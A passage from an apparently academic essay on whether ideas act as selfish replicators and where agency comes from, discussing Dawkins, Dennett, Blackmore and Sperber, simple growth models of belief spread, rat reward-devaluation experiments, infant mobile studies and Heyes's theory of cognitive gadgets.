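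Dawkins's most convincing example, which he added in a later edition, is a small change to a song lyric. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but most people sing "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggested that a child who doesn't know the words hears the "s" and "k" of "sake" above the other voices and sings what she has heard. If he is right, the extra words spread even though nobody prefers them or gains from singing them. He had no data, but he thought a few people could get some by singing "God saves our gracious Queen" and seeing whether others followed.

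Dawkins made the comparison with disease prominent in *Viruses of the Mind* (1991). He argued that a virus needs surroundings that copy information accurately and then carry out the instructions in it. Cells and computers do both, and he thought that brains do both less reliably but well enough. Children reproduce the accent around them so closely that a listener can often tell where they grew up, and most people follow their parents' religion. A person who converts after hearing a powerful preacher has instead caught the belief "horizontally", as one catches measles. Dawkins also listed symptoms of infection, including a conviction that is not based on evidence and a belief that this lack of evidence is a virtue.

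Dawkins denied that science is a virus. He argued that scientific ideas spread because people test them, whereas a virus spreads solely because it contains the instruction to spread it. In making this exception, he concedes that what people do with an idea can explain its success. Religious people also argue about doctrine and sometimes abandon it, as the former priest Anthony Kenny, one of Dawkins's own examples, did. Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, objects that Dawkins plays down the role of truth and logic in the survival of theories. If people can judge ideas, as Dawkins's account of science requires, the comparison with a virus will fit some beliefs much better than others.

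### A belief that costs its holders children

A simple model shows how a belief can spread although it reduces the number of its holders' children. Suppose that people without the belief exactly replace themselves in each generation, while the belief cuts its holders' number of children by a share *c*. All the holders' children adopt it. When they grow up, each of them converts *h* other people. As long as holders are rare enough not to run out of people to convert, their number is multiplied in each generation by

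(1 − *c*)(1 + *h*).

If *c* is 0.2 and *h* is 0.5, a hundred holders have 80 children, where a hundred other people would have had 100. Those 80 convert 40 more people, which makes 120 holders, so the number of holders grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation and reaches about 620 after ten. If nobody converts anyone, *h* is 0, the factor is 0.8, and about 11 holders remain after ten generations. The number of holders stays constant when *h* equals *c*/(1 − *c*), which here is 0.25, because the 80 children then convert the 20 people needed to make up the loss.

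The result depends on the assumptions. If a fifth of the holders' children abandon the belief before they convert anyone, the factor falls from 1.2 to 0.96 and the belief slowly disappears. Growth also stops once everybody holds the belief, because nobody is left to convert, and the whole population then shrinks by a fifth in each generation. Cloak similarly said that cultural instructions can't destroy their hosts faster than they spread.

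Celibacy can't spread in this model, because when *c* is 1 there are no children to convert others and the factor is zero. Dawkins's priests instead recruit other people's sons themselves. If each holder directly recruits *k* members of the next generation, the factor becomes (1 − *c*) + *k*, and a celibate priesthood keeps its numbers when each priest recruits one successor.

The model therefore supports the claim that ideas can spread without benefiting their holders, but only if benefit means having more children. People want many other things. Blackmore (1999) argued in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that ideas such as birth control and small families can spread even though they work against the genes of the people who adopt them. But a woman who wants two children and has two has what she wanted. Her friends may copy her because they see that she is happy. An individualist can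 accept every number in the model and add that *h* is high because people have good reasons to adopt the belief.

Dennett describes a rival view of culture, which treats cultural items as goods that rational people choose. On this view, Coca-Cola bottles multiply because people prefer Coke, and if advertising has fooled the buyers, the explanation lies in what the advertisers want. Dennett counters with the example of the sweet tooth. Recipes, crops and trade routes have spread by exploiting an inherited liking for sugar, probably reducing human genetic fitness overall. This shows that people's tastes can lead them to do things that are bad for their genes, but not that someone who bakes a cake because she likes cake is any less the author of what she does.

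### What it adds to speak of an idea's interests

Nothing in the growth model has a goal. The letters *c* and *h* stand for rates, and the same arithmetic would describe a savings account that charged a fee of 20 percent each year and then added a bonus of 50 percent. Nobody would say that the balance was trying to grow. The belief also fails the test for goal-directed action, because when people stop converting, it becomes rarer but doesn't adjust. Its holders may notice falling attendance and try a different sermon, but then the holders have the goal.

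Something more like a goal appears when versions of a belief compete. Suppose a preacher adds a promise of reward, which raises *h* from 0.5 to 0.6 and the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.28. If the two versions start with equal numbers, the revised one has nearly twice as many holders after ten generations. Many such changes could produce a doctrine that looks designed to win converts, even if nobody designed it. But neither version does anything different as their shares of the population change.

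Dawkins called memes selfish, but he wrote that the idea of purpose "is only a metaphor" for both genes and memes. Saying that genes try to increase their numbers means that the genes we find tend to be those whose effects increased their numbers. Critics who say he credits ideas with motives are therefore wrong about his stated view, though his language makes the mistake easy. In a note to the 1989 edition, he described his designs on human culture as "modest almost to vanishing point" and said he wasn't sure that culture meets the conditions for Darwinian evolution. He ends his chapter on memes by declaring that humans alone can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators", because humans have foresight and replicators don't, so on his account people are the agents.

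Dennett defends the metaphor of ideas acting through people as a use of the intentional stance. He thinks biologists should always ask "*Cui bono?*", or who benefits, because the answer may be something they had not considered. For example, asking what is good for the phrase "the sake of" draws attention to how well it carries across a noisy room. Asking which words a child is most likely to hear could lead to the same point, but the question about benefit may bring it to mind sooner.

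The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks this way of reasoning leads people astray. *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013) quotes him describing two kinds of story that people find too attractive. One has a large, kindly agent who intends everything for the best. The other has small, hidden agents whose agendas conflict with ours, as in tales of demonic possession, and he puts selfish genes and memes in this group. He accepts that genes evolve by natural selection, as cells and organisms do, but objects to treating them as the agents behind everything else.

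The blog post replies that descriptions at different levels can all be true, just as ballistics doesn't disprove atomic physics. Godfrey-Smith would agree, but the post also calls the account in terms of genes and memes the most complete one available, which is the step he warns against. His warning is limited, though, because a story can be appealing and still be true. It is also slightly awkward for him that he explains an idea's popularity by its psychological appeal instead of its truth, as Dawkins did with religion.

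In a set of reviews and replies (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) about Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Dennett said he had expected the book to give examples of scientists misled by talk of agents, but had found none. Godfrey-Smith admitted that he had not counted the good and bad results of such talk, but he offered a case in which searching for a hidden beneficiary gives the wrong answer.

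In a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli, some organisms carry gene A and others carry gene B. Either gene makes its carrier produce a chemical that helps its neighbours but harms the carrier, and no organism can survive with both genes. If carriers of A live among carriers of B, while organisms with neither gene live among their own kind, both genes spread. Yet carriers of A never help other carriers of A. Someone who believed that altruism lasts only when copies of the same gene receive the benefits would expect this altruism to die out.

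Dennett could say that A and B both benefit, but Godfrey-Smith replies that this only repeats that both do well. One artificial case can't show how often such errors occur in practice, but it suggests that we can avoid them by going back to who meets whom and what happens to each. For culture, that means using talk of interests to come up with possible values for *c* and *h*, and then measuring them.

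### Whether people copy ideas or rebuild them

Competition between versions can improve a doctrine only if learners preserve the improvements. Dawkins admitted that he was on "shaky ground" here, because a scientist who passes on an idea usually changes it. If each learner preserves a feature 90 percent of the time, it has only a 12 percent chance of surviving 20 copyings in a row. The preacher's added promise makes the belief grow about 7 percent faster per generation, but if one holder in ten reverts to the old version in each generation, the new version declines by about 4 percent per generation relative to the old one.

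Nevertheless, many customs and stories have lasted through far more than 20 retellings. Dawkins dealt with this by defining a meme as whatever is common to all the brains that hold it. The meme of Darwin's theory is then the part that everyone who understands the theory shares, and individual differences don't count as copying errors. That makes copying accurate by definition, but it doesn't explain why so many people end up with the same part.

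In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber's main objection was that cultural items can be very similar and causally linked without being a case of memetic inheritance. In his view, the stability of culture itself needs explaining and can't be taken as proof that people copy accurately.

Suppose a child hears a story about a girl whose parents forbid her to open a door, but misses the sentence in which she opens it. When the child retells the story, she will probably have the girl open the door anyway, because the story would be dull if the girl obeyed. Both versions then include the opening of the door, although the child never heard that part. Sperber uses the term cultural attraction for the general tendency of retellings to drift towards forms that people find easy to reconstruct.

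Attraction can preserve a feature that copying alone would lose. If tellers who heard a version with the opening of the door omit it 10 percent of the time, and tellers who heard a version without it add it half the time, the share of versions that include it settles at about 83 percent over many retellings, even if the first version left it out.

Selection between versions can still have an effect. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) treats culture as a population of items whose frequencies change, and regards attraction as a form of selection only in certain circumstances. In a 2002 model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd that included both attraction and selection, selection alone determined the final outcome. *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* (Claidière and Sperber, 2007) replied that this result depends on treating attraction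 as deterministic. If attraction only makes some changes more probable than others, as with the child's story, both processes affect the outcome.

Sperber's objection barely affects the growth model, which counts converts regardless of how they came to hold the belief. It is a stronger objection to the idea that customs look designed because the most contagious versions survived, since much of their form may come from what human minds find natural. In his 2011 review, Dennett himself limited the scope of memes, suggesting that the concept works best for the earliest stages of culture and for simple units such as words.

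The objection supports a smaller role for individuals than it might seem to. The child who puts the missing sentence back hasn't decided to preserve a tradition, and probably doesn't know that she has added anything. Her psychology explains the addition, but mostly through traits she shares with other listeners, and not through any choice of hers.

### Blackmore on the self

If culture shapes minds as well as passing between them, the self may be one of its products. Dawkins's "Viruses of the Mind" opens with a passage in which Dennett describes the human mind as "an artifact created when memes restructure a human brain". Dennett's evidence was that literate minds differ greatly from illiterate ones, and Chinese minds from French ones. His view is close to Vygotsky's account of self-control, and in both, people are still agents.

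Cloak described one way this could happen. I keep my food to myself until you start biting me for it, and then I find it better to share. In time I may carry both the instruction to share and the instruction to punish. I then feel bad whenever I want to keep my food, and you seldom need to bite anyone. Cloak called the result a "happy 'self-controlled' food sharer". On his account, self-control is other people's control that a person has internalized, but he did not conclude that the sharer is an illusion.

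The British psychologist Susan Blackmore argues in *The Meme Machine* (1999) that memes created the illusion of an inner self because this helps them replicate. She calls the self the "selfplex", a large collection of memes that use a single body to protect and spread themselves. In her account, people who say "I believe" defend an idea more warmly than people who merely mention it, so more people hear the idea. Talking this way also strengthens the impression that somebody inside holds the opinions and makes the decisions.

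Blackmore gives two main reasons to think that this impression is false and that memes explain it. In *Dismantling the selfplex*, she says that no self can be found in the brain, and that a false sense of self does not obviously help people to reproduce, so the explanation is unlikely to be genetic. This inference is weak, because a creature that keeps track of its own body, debts and promises might do better than one that doesn't, and a somewhat mistaken idea of itself could be a by-product. In *New Scientist*, Blackmore (1999) asked readers to flex a wrist whenever they liked and consider whether they had started the movement. She then turned to Libet's experiments, which give little support to such radical conclusions.

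Dennett called the self a "benign user illusion", but Blackmore thinks it is harmful. *Waking from the Meme Dream* urges its audience to wake up by seeing that ordinary life is such a dream. Jeffery points out that Blackmore offers her readers quite a few value judgments as well as a description of culture. Critics object that her theory leaves no self for her to persuade.

Blackmore has a good reply to the charge of contradiction. She denies that there is a persisting inner self, but she can still accept that there are human beings whose brains change when they read a book. A person does not need an inner self to stop believing in one, just as he does not need a ghost inside him to stop believing in ghosts.

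But with this reply, the theory loses much of what made it startling. A person who follows an argument, weighs it and changes their mind is acting on reasons, which is all individualists need to claim. They don't have to suppose that the person's beliefs and desires belong to a separate inner controller.

Blackmore could answer that weighing an argument is itself only some memes displacing others. Her readers' agreement would then show that her theory spreads well, but would not yet be a reason to think it true. She could add, as Dawkins did for science, that careful readers favour theories with good evidence. That restores the link between agreement and truth, but only by relying on people who can judge evidence.

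The theory also has a problem of order, similar to the regress in the ascription view. Dawkins said that memes need brains that can already imitate. To imitate a neighbour, a creature has to attend to what the neighbour does and produce something similar, and presumably it was already looking for food and avoiding danger. Memes could not have given it those abilities. At most, Blackmore's theory explains how people came to think of themselves as inner owners of their beliefs, not how they came to pursue goals.

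### A limited defence of mind parasites

*Parasites of the Mind* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2018) defends a much narrower version of the argument. It begins with what Boudry and Hofhuis call Millikan's challenge, after the philosopher Ruth Millikan: since people use culture for their own purposes, how could a cultural item acquire a new purpose that conflicts with theirs? They say that talk of selfish memes is empty unless someone can answer this.

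They reject "panmemetics", the view that culture is nothing but a swarm of selfish agents. They also think it too permissive to count every biologically maladaptive custom as a parasite, because a custom such as having small families may be exactly what its holders want. They reserve "parasite" for certain systems of false belief that cultural evolution has designed and that work against their holders' interests. Their main example is the belief in witches in early modern Europe.

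False beliefs are a sensible place to look for ideas that act through their holders. People's reasons usually explain why they keep a true and useful belief, but they are a weaker explanation when the belief is false and harms them, so features that help the belief spread become a more likely cause. A false belief may also persist because it comforts people, serves someone in power, or is easy to arrive at without much teaching. To meet Millikan's challenge, a historian would need to show that versions of the belief differed, that the more contagious versions displaced the others, and that nobody had planned the result. The same standard applies to recent descriptions of some AI personas as parasites.

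In *Comment on Boudry* (2018), Dennett welcomed the proposal and suggested that memetics is best understood as a perspective that psychologists, anthropologists and historians can use on occasion, not as a separate science. This is much weaker than the claim that ideas are agents. Even if a system of beliefs has a purpose that conflicts with its holders' purposes, it has one only in the sense that a thorn has the purpose of keeping animals away. Selection can give a thorn that purpose without making it an agent. Similarly, a belief in witches leads to an accusation only when a frightened villager makes one.

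## Studies of animals, infants and children

In 1981 two psychologists at Cambridge published a good test of goal-directed action in rats, which the rats passed. Since rats have no language and no teachers, this suggests that people don't need a culture to teach them to pursue goals.

### Rats and a spoiled reward

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to do so in order to get the food. A simpler explanation is that each mouthful strengthens the rat's tendency to press whenever it sees the lever, so it presses without expecting anything. Watching the rat press can't settle which explanation is right, because it would press either way.

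The two explanations imply different behavior if the food loses its value after training. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food from the lever and others an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually do this by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. All the rats could then press the lever, but no food came. Those with an aversion to the food from the lever pressed it less than the others.

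Adams and Dickinson had to withhold the food during the test, because otherwise the rats could have learned then that pressing led to something nasty. Instead the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. If past rewards had simply stamped in a tendency to press, it would have survived, since nothing unpleasant had ever followed a press. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference between these rats and those averse to the free food, because Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

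However, rats don't always know what they want. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water and then fell ill once. At the next test, they pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime. The illness had changed how they would react to the drink, but they had to taste it to find out. A man who was sick after eating oysters may likewise order them again and find he can't stand them only when he tastes one.

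Rescorla had found that rats cut back without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close an action was to the reward. They trained 16 rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sugar water, eight rats immediately got lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other eight got it six hours later, too late to affect how they valued the drink. In the next day's test, the first eight performed the second action less often than the others did, but the first action about as often. In a further experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after drinking, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again. Those rats also cut back on the first action. The illness was therefore enough to make rats cut back on the action nearest the reward, but they cut back on the earlier one only after experiencing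 the drink's new value by tasting it again.

Rats can also fail the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which lever to press for sugar pellets in response to each of two signals. Some then became ill after eating the pellets and came to eat far fewer of them. Yet in a test without pellets, these rats pressed as much as rats that had received harmless injections. They pressed less than the others only when pressing produced pellets again. Rats normally pass the test early in training and become less sensitive to the value of the reward as training continues.

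The passes are more convincing because some rats fail. The failures are also a problem for the ascription view at this lowest grade of agency, since the experimenters treated the rats that failed much like those that passed. The two groups differed in how their behaviour depended on its outcome. At least at this grade, the passes also count against the claim in *A Unified Theory of Language* that animals have no agency.

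Balleine and colleagues housed their rats in groups of four, so the experiments do not show that a rat raised alone would act for goals. But the other rats did not teach them to press levers or tell them that the sugar water had gone bad, so the results fit Tomasello's account.

### Infants who move a mobile

Prinz's view that children get their intentions from interacting with adults would face a problem if infants acted for goals at a few months old. The best-known possible examples are infants who learn that kicking moves a mobile, as Rovee and Rovee reported in 1969. In this set-up, which Cosmos describes, a baby lies in a crib under a mobile with one end of a ribbon tied to her foot. Her kicks may or may not move the mobile, depending on where the researcher ties the other end.

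Psychologists traditionally explained the result as reinforcement. The baby likes to see the mobile move, so she repeats the kicks that come before the movement. *Development of Infant Agency*, Aliza Sloan's dissertation, tests a different explanation that Kelso and Fuchs proposed in 2016. In their mathematical model, the baby and the mobile become coupled. A kick moves the mobile, the movement encourages more kicking, and the feedback grows until the baby suddenly realises that she is the one moving it.

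Earlier researchers had recorded the baby's movements but not the mobile's, and Sloan measured both. In the conference poster *Dynamics of Agency Formation*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2022) used the total distance an infant's tethered foot had travelled to calculate its speed and acceleration. One infant's movement sped up most sharply at about 95 seconds and was fastest at about 178 seconds. Because the calculation used one-minute windows, it is better at showing that a burst of kicking occurred than at detecting a sudden insight. The infants fell into three groups, which differed in the timing and size of the sharpest change.

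In *Meaning from movement and stillness* (2023), Sloan, Jones and Kelso concluded from a study of three- to four-month-olds that the emergence of agency "can take the form of a punctuated self-organizing process". An earlier version, *On the emergence of agency* (2022), had "takes" where the published one has "can take". The weaker wording is easier to defend because the infants differed so much.

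The babies' pauses may be more informative than their bursts of kicking. Florida Atlantic University's *That A-Ha Moment* reports that babies often stopped kicking, waited for the mobile to come to rest, and then kicked again. Sloan argued that a baby merely responding to a pleasing sight should have kicked more instead of stopping. A baby who pauses can compare what happens when she kicks with what happens when she doesn't, which would let her check whether she is moving the mobile. But reinforcement could also produce pauses, because babies get tired and, if the moving mobile is the reward, have little need to kick until it stops.

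In Florida Atlantic University's *Eureka! Groundbreaking Study Uncovers Origin of ‘Conscious Awareness’*, Kelso goes much further and says that babies become aware that they can make things happen "in the world. Intentionally." Recordings of a foot and a mobile can't show awareness directly. Researchers could follow the rat experiments more closely by letting a baby watch the mobile until she was bored with it, then checking whether she kicked less while it hung still.

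The findings from these infants don't refute Prinz either, because by three months their parents have had plenty of time to copy their faces and answer their noises. But they do raise doubt about which part of those exchanges matters. A mobile responds to every kick, as an attentive parent might, but doesn't interpret the baby as having intentions. If a mobile can help a baby discover what she controls, she may need her parents' reliable responses rather than their belief that she is an agent.

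### Reading as a model for the mind

The British psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes the strongest empirical case that culture builds human mental abilities. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) begins with the example of reading. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for human genes to have evolved for it. Yet more than 80 percent of people now have the specialised mental mechanisms that reading depends on, which they acquire through demonstration, instruction and correction by other people. Reading therefore shows that a specialised mental mechanism can be nearly universal and work well without being an instinct.

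Heyes thinks the same is true of imitation, mindreading, language and the conscious rules by which people decide whom to copy. But she thinks infants inherit a "starter kit", which includes a friendlier temperament than that of other apes, more interest in faces and voices, and greater powers of general learning and self-control. Newborns, for example, turn their heads further to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than the same blobs upside down. They also seem to enjoy events they control, which would help to explain the appeal of the mobile.

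At a few months old, babies start to look where other people are looking. Some researchers regard this as an early inherited form of mindreading, but Heyes suggests that ordinary learning from reward could explain it. A baby who likes faces will often be looking at someone's face when that person turns towards something interesting. If the baby also finds that people who meet her eyes are more likely to smile or talk to her, she could learn to follow the gaze of people who have just looked at her.

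Heyes proposes a test for where an ability comes from. A researcher first asks whether a child's surroundings contain enough usable information to learn it. If they don't, the missing information must be inherited through genes. If they do, the researcher checks what the ability varies with. Heyes attributes it to nurture if it varies with what a child could discover alone or through the simple social learning found in many animals, and to culture if it varies with what earlier generations passed on, such as a vocabulary or a method of teaching.

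The test gives stronger evidence against learning than for it. A child can't have learned an ability from information that was absent, but if the information was present, she may have learned from it or may have inherited something that made learning unnecessary. In *Cognitive gadgets: A provocative but flawed manifesto* (2019), the psychologist Marco Del Giudice accuses Heyes of a double standard on this point. He says she treats any evidence against a rigid instinct as support for learning, although there are many possibilities in between. A taste for sweet things, for example, is present at birth, but years of meals shape what a person likes to eat.

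Heyes replies that gadgets and instincts are the two ends of a continuum, and that she never denied there are cases in between. She objects that critics who favour the middle seldom say how to find out what genes and culture each contribute. To learn what either contributes, researchers have to vary it. She admits that every available method is fallible, so her case depends on several methods supporting the same conclusion.

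Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019) also think that social interaction is important, but in *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology* they object that Heyes reduces it to stimuli that reach a child and responses that follow. They think she neglects joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to something together, and leaves almost no place for decision-making, understanding and reasoning. Even if she is right about every gadget, showing that culture produces agents would take a further argument, because her theory is about particular mechanisms that agents use.

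### Whether newborns imitate

Imitation is important to both sides. Prinz's mirror games require adults to copy infants, and Dawkins said that memes need brains that can already imitate. Imitation is also harder than it looks. A boy who copies a man clasping his hands behind his back can't see his own hands, so he somehow has to match what he sees of the man's body to what he feels of his own.

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborn babies imitate facial expressions and hand movements. If they do, people must inherit some way of matching what they see to their own movements, because a newborn has had almost no chance to learn it. Some laboratories replicated the finding and others questioned it. Heyes cites a large longitudinal study (Oostenbroek et al., 2016) that tested 11 gestures and found no imitation of any of them. Morin, who is generally critical of Heyes's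 theory, describes the original experiments as refuted in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?* (2019). "Refuted" is a strong word when laboratories have disagreed for decades, but the finding is at least too uncertain to support a theory of innate imitation.

Heyes argues that children learn to match the actions they see with the movements they make. A baby who watches her own hand sees it close as she feels it close, and after many repetitions the sight and the movement become linked. She can't see her own face directly, but she can see it in a mirror, or see an adult smile back when she smiles. These links allow her to copy other people. She needs only the kind of associative learning that researchers have found in every group of animals they have tested.

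Training experiments support this explanation. Adults don't normally imitate robots, but after a short period in which they made a movement each time a robot made a similar one, they imitated robots as much as they imitated people. Learned links also explain some limits on imitation. People who have watched someone press a sequence of keys can reproduce it with their fingers in the same positions, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs. An inborn mechanism for matching other people's bodies to our own should work in both of those cases too.

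These experiments show that experience can alter imitation in people who already imitate, but not that experience created the ability. Heyes accepts this but says the results favour her theory because it predicted them, while the rival theory has trouble explaining them. The primatologist Andrew Whiten asks where children could get all the experience her theory requires, since parents spend most of the day cooking or changing nappies, not copying their toddlers' movements. Chimpanzees and orangutans have also copied an experimenter who touched the back of his head, though surely nobody had ever copied them doing it. Heyes answers that learners build up a stock of small movements that they can recombine, as a speaker can understand a new sentence made of familiar words. She agrees that more information about children's everyday experience would be valuable.

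If the newborn findings are wrong, imitation could still have an inherited basis that matures after birth, as teeth do. But if Heyes is right, the usual account of memes needs to change, because ideas that spread by imitation would depend on an ability that people partly build in one another through a kind of learning that rats also have.

### Signers who had few words for thoughts

If Prinz is right that ascribing intentions comes before having them, evidence that culture teaches mindreading would also be evidence about where intentions come from. Heyes defends only the claim that culture teaches mindreading.

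Nichols and colleagues reconstruct her argument as an analogy between reading and mindreading. A reader infers meaning from ink, and a mindreader infers embarrassment from a blush. Both abilities develop slowly, take effort, use specialised areas of the brain, and differ between cultures. Each has an associated disorder, dyslexia for reading and autism for mindreading. People have to be taught to read, so perhaps they are taught to mindread too. The analogy rules out some common arguments that mindreading is an instinct, because specialised brain areas and heritable disorders can't prove that it is innate if reading also has them, but it doesn't show that anybody teaches mindreading.

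Better evidence comes from Nicaragua, where a sign language developed recently enough for researchers to compare people who learned it at different stages. Heyes describes a study by Pyers and Senghas (2009) of two cohorts of deaf signers. The first cohort learned the language when it had very few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and the second learned it later, when it had more. Pyers and Senghas gave both cohorts a false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person will act on a mistaken belief. For example, a man who didn't see his keys being moved will look for them where he left them. The first cohort was less likely to pass.

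The first cohort of signers was ten years older, so its members had ten more years to examine their own thoughts and watch how others behaved. If people work out for themselves that beliefs can be false, the older signers should have done better. Heyes concludes that conversation about the mind matters more than private reflection.

But the cohorts probably differed in more than their words for thoughts. A young language has fewer ways to discuss anything, including plans, excuses and what happened yesterday. People who learned it at that stage may have missed many kinds of conversation, any of which might help someone understand mistakes. The study supports the view that some part of this experience matters, but it can't isolate the effect of signs for mental states.

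It also provides little evidence about intentions. The first cohort had trouble with false beliefs, not with wanting or pursuing things, and they may still have had some understanding of others. Heyes herself is persuaded by the philosopher Richard Moore's argument that communication can begin with only a basic grasp of what other people are trying to do and what they have or haven't seen. Prinz's sequence requires children to ascribe intentions, which they might do long before they understand that beliefs can be false.

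Heyes also relies on studies in which talk about the mind improves children's scores on tests of mindreading. Morin finds this unsurprising, since the tests are themselves verbal. He adds that reading is a poor comparison for mindreading because children never learn to read without training. Heyes reports only a difference of degree in the Nicaraguan case, where the first cohort was *less likely* to pass.

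### Where infants and apes look

Evidence that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk would challenge Heyes more directly. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers record their eye movements. They might show an infant a toy being moved while a person isn't looking, and check whether the infant looks towards the place where the person will wrongly search. Several experiments like this suggested that infants expect people to act on false beliefs, and a 2016 study suggested the same about apes. Heyes accepts that if these results come from the same mechanism as adult mindreading, mindreading can't be a cognitive gadget, because it would appear in infants before conversation and in apes without it.

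She offers two other explanations. One is that people have two systems, a fast one that tracks mental states roughly and a slower one that they learn to use in deliberate thought. The other, which she calls submentalizing, is that infants and apes respond to simple features of what they see, such as colours and movements, and don't represent beliefs. She cites experiments in which a demanding second task interfered with people's deliberate mindreading but not with the fast, automatic kind. Some autistic people also reason correctly about beliefs when asked, even though their eye movements don't show the usual anticipation. Both findings suggest that mindreading involves at least two mechanisms.

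Morin originally supported the infant research. When he first read Heyes's explanation of a well-known 2007 experiment by Southgate, Senju and Csibra, he thought it far-fetched. Other researchers then had trouble replicating the experiment. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018), for example, examined whether four non-verbal measures of infant mindreading were replicable and valid. Morin came to share Heyes's doubts about the evidence, but he still doesn't believe that later data confirmed her explanation.

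An unreliable measure can't show whether infants understand false beliefs. Heyes has also made her theory harder to refute by treating the mindreading that appears without words as a separate ability. That may well be correct, but it means that researchers recognise the ability she attributes to culture mostly by what people say.

### What twins can show

Twin studies try to measure how far genes explain the differences between people. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary. Suppose that genes account for a share *a* of the variation in some skill, and that growing up in the same home accounts for a share *c*. Identical twins should then have a correlation of *a* + *c*, and fraternal twins a correlation of *a*/2 + *c*. The difference between these is *a*/2, so a simple estimate of heritability is

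*a* = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation).

Heritability would be 0.30 if identical twins had a correlation of 0.60 and fraternal twins 0.45, and zero if the two correlations were equal.

Hughes and colleagues (2005) found that mindreading ability was equally correlated in identical and fraternal five-year-old twins. Heyes took this as a sign that genes contribute very little to differences in the skill. Del Giudice replied that she had left out part of the result. Hughes and colleagues found no genetic influence specific to mindreading, but genetic influence shared with verbal ability accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in mindreading. Other twin studies have put the heritability of mindreading between 15 and 35 percent.

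The shared influence does not clearly count against Heyes's account. If children learn about minds through conversation, those who inherit a talent for language should learn faster, and mindreading would look partly heritable. Her position on imitation was weaker. In a study of two-year-olds, McEwen and colleagues (2007) found that identical twins were more alike in imitation than fraternal twins, and estimated heritability at 30 percent. Heyes's book reported that identical twins were no more alike, an error she conceded. She added that her case on imitation rests on training experiments, and that the genes might affect attention or motivation instead of imitation itself.

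Del Giudice also argues that heritability, whether high or low, is the wrong measure for this dispute. It reflects how much genetic differences explain differences between people, so it can be close to zero for a trait that depends entirely on genes. Nearly everyone inherits two legs, for example, and most people with fewer lost one to an accident or disease. Chess is a cultural invention, but interest in it and aptitude for it are 40 to 50 percent heritable. If heritability were a sign of instinct, chess would be more instinctive than mindreading.

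The estimates also depend on the population. If every child in a study heard roughly the same amount of talk about thoughts and feelings, such talk couldn't explain why some children did better than others, even if none could have learned mindreading without it. Heyes had warned in her book that genes may appear more important simply because the people in a study grew up in similar surroundings. A twin study therefore can't show whether a child would develop mindreading without other people, since both twins always grow up around others.

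### Reading or puberty

Comparisons between countries avoid part of this problem, because they include a wider range of upbringings. Children in the United States and Australia acquire some parts of mindreading in a different order from children in China and Iran. One study found that Samoan children were markedly late to pass tests of mindreading. Such a delay might be expected in Samoa, given Duranti's observation that members of its councils seldom speculate about motives.

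Del Giudice thinks Heyes makes too much of these differences. The order usually changes for only two of the five tasks researchers use, and the rest of the sequence is stable. Researchers who returned to Samoa also suggested that the delay might partly reflect how children there dealt with the test. A child who rarely hears adults discuss other people's thoughts may find the question strange but still be able to answer it.

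Morin compares mindreading with puberty. Puberty starts at very different ages in different societies, partly for social reasons. Girls whose fathers are absent, for example, start earlier on average. Nobody concludes that puberty is a cultural invention, because it happens everywhere. Reading is different, since most societies in history had no writing until they met people who had it. Morin says that Heyes gives no reason to think mindreading is closer to reading than to puberty. A society whose healthy adults never came to understand false beliefs would be such a reason. The first Nicaraguan cohort comes closer to that than any comparison between countries, but it was a group with an unusual history, not a whole society.

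Morin also disputes Heyes's proposal that gadgets spread because groups with better ways of learning cooperated more successfully, and so gained members or founded new groups. He argues that reading, which Heyes uses as her model of a gadget, didn't spread this way. At most four civilisations invented writing independently, and the fall of ancient Egypt did not stop the spread of the alphabet that had begun there. Writing passed easily from one people to another, and for most of its history only a small minority in each could read. Small numbers of inventors also designed many writing systems deliberately, whereas Heyes thinks that no one designed mindreading or imitation.

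If Morin is right, reading is a good example of what culture can do to a mind but a poor guide to how the older abilities arose. In her reply to the other critics, Heyes acknowledged that she wrote relatively little in her book about how selection would work.

### Self-control

Self-control is closer to agency than imitation or mindreading is, and Vygotsky had claimed that children acquire it from other people. Psychologists study it as executive functions, which include holding back an impulse, keeping something in mind and switching between tasks. In her book, Heyes attributed the human advantage in these functions to the inherited starter kit, though she thought learning and culture also developed them.

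In *Executive functions are cognitive gadgets* (2019), Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel argued that she had conceded too much, and applied her own reasoning about imitation to executive functions. People usually prefer repeating a task to switching, but experimenters can reduce or abolish this preference by rewarding switches. Practice at holding back one response seldom improves self-control in general, just as practice at copying with the fingers doesn't improve copying with the thumbs. Groups also differ. Conflicting signals disrupt the actions of Calvinists less, and those of Catholics more, than those of similar people without a religion. East Asian children often do better than Western children on tests of executive function.

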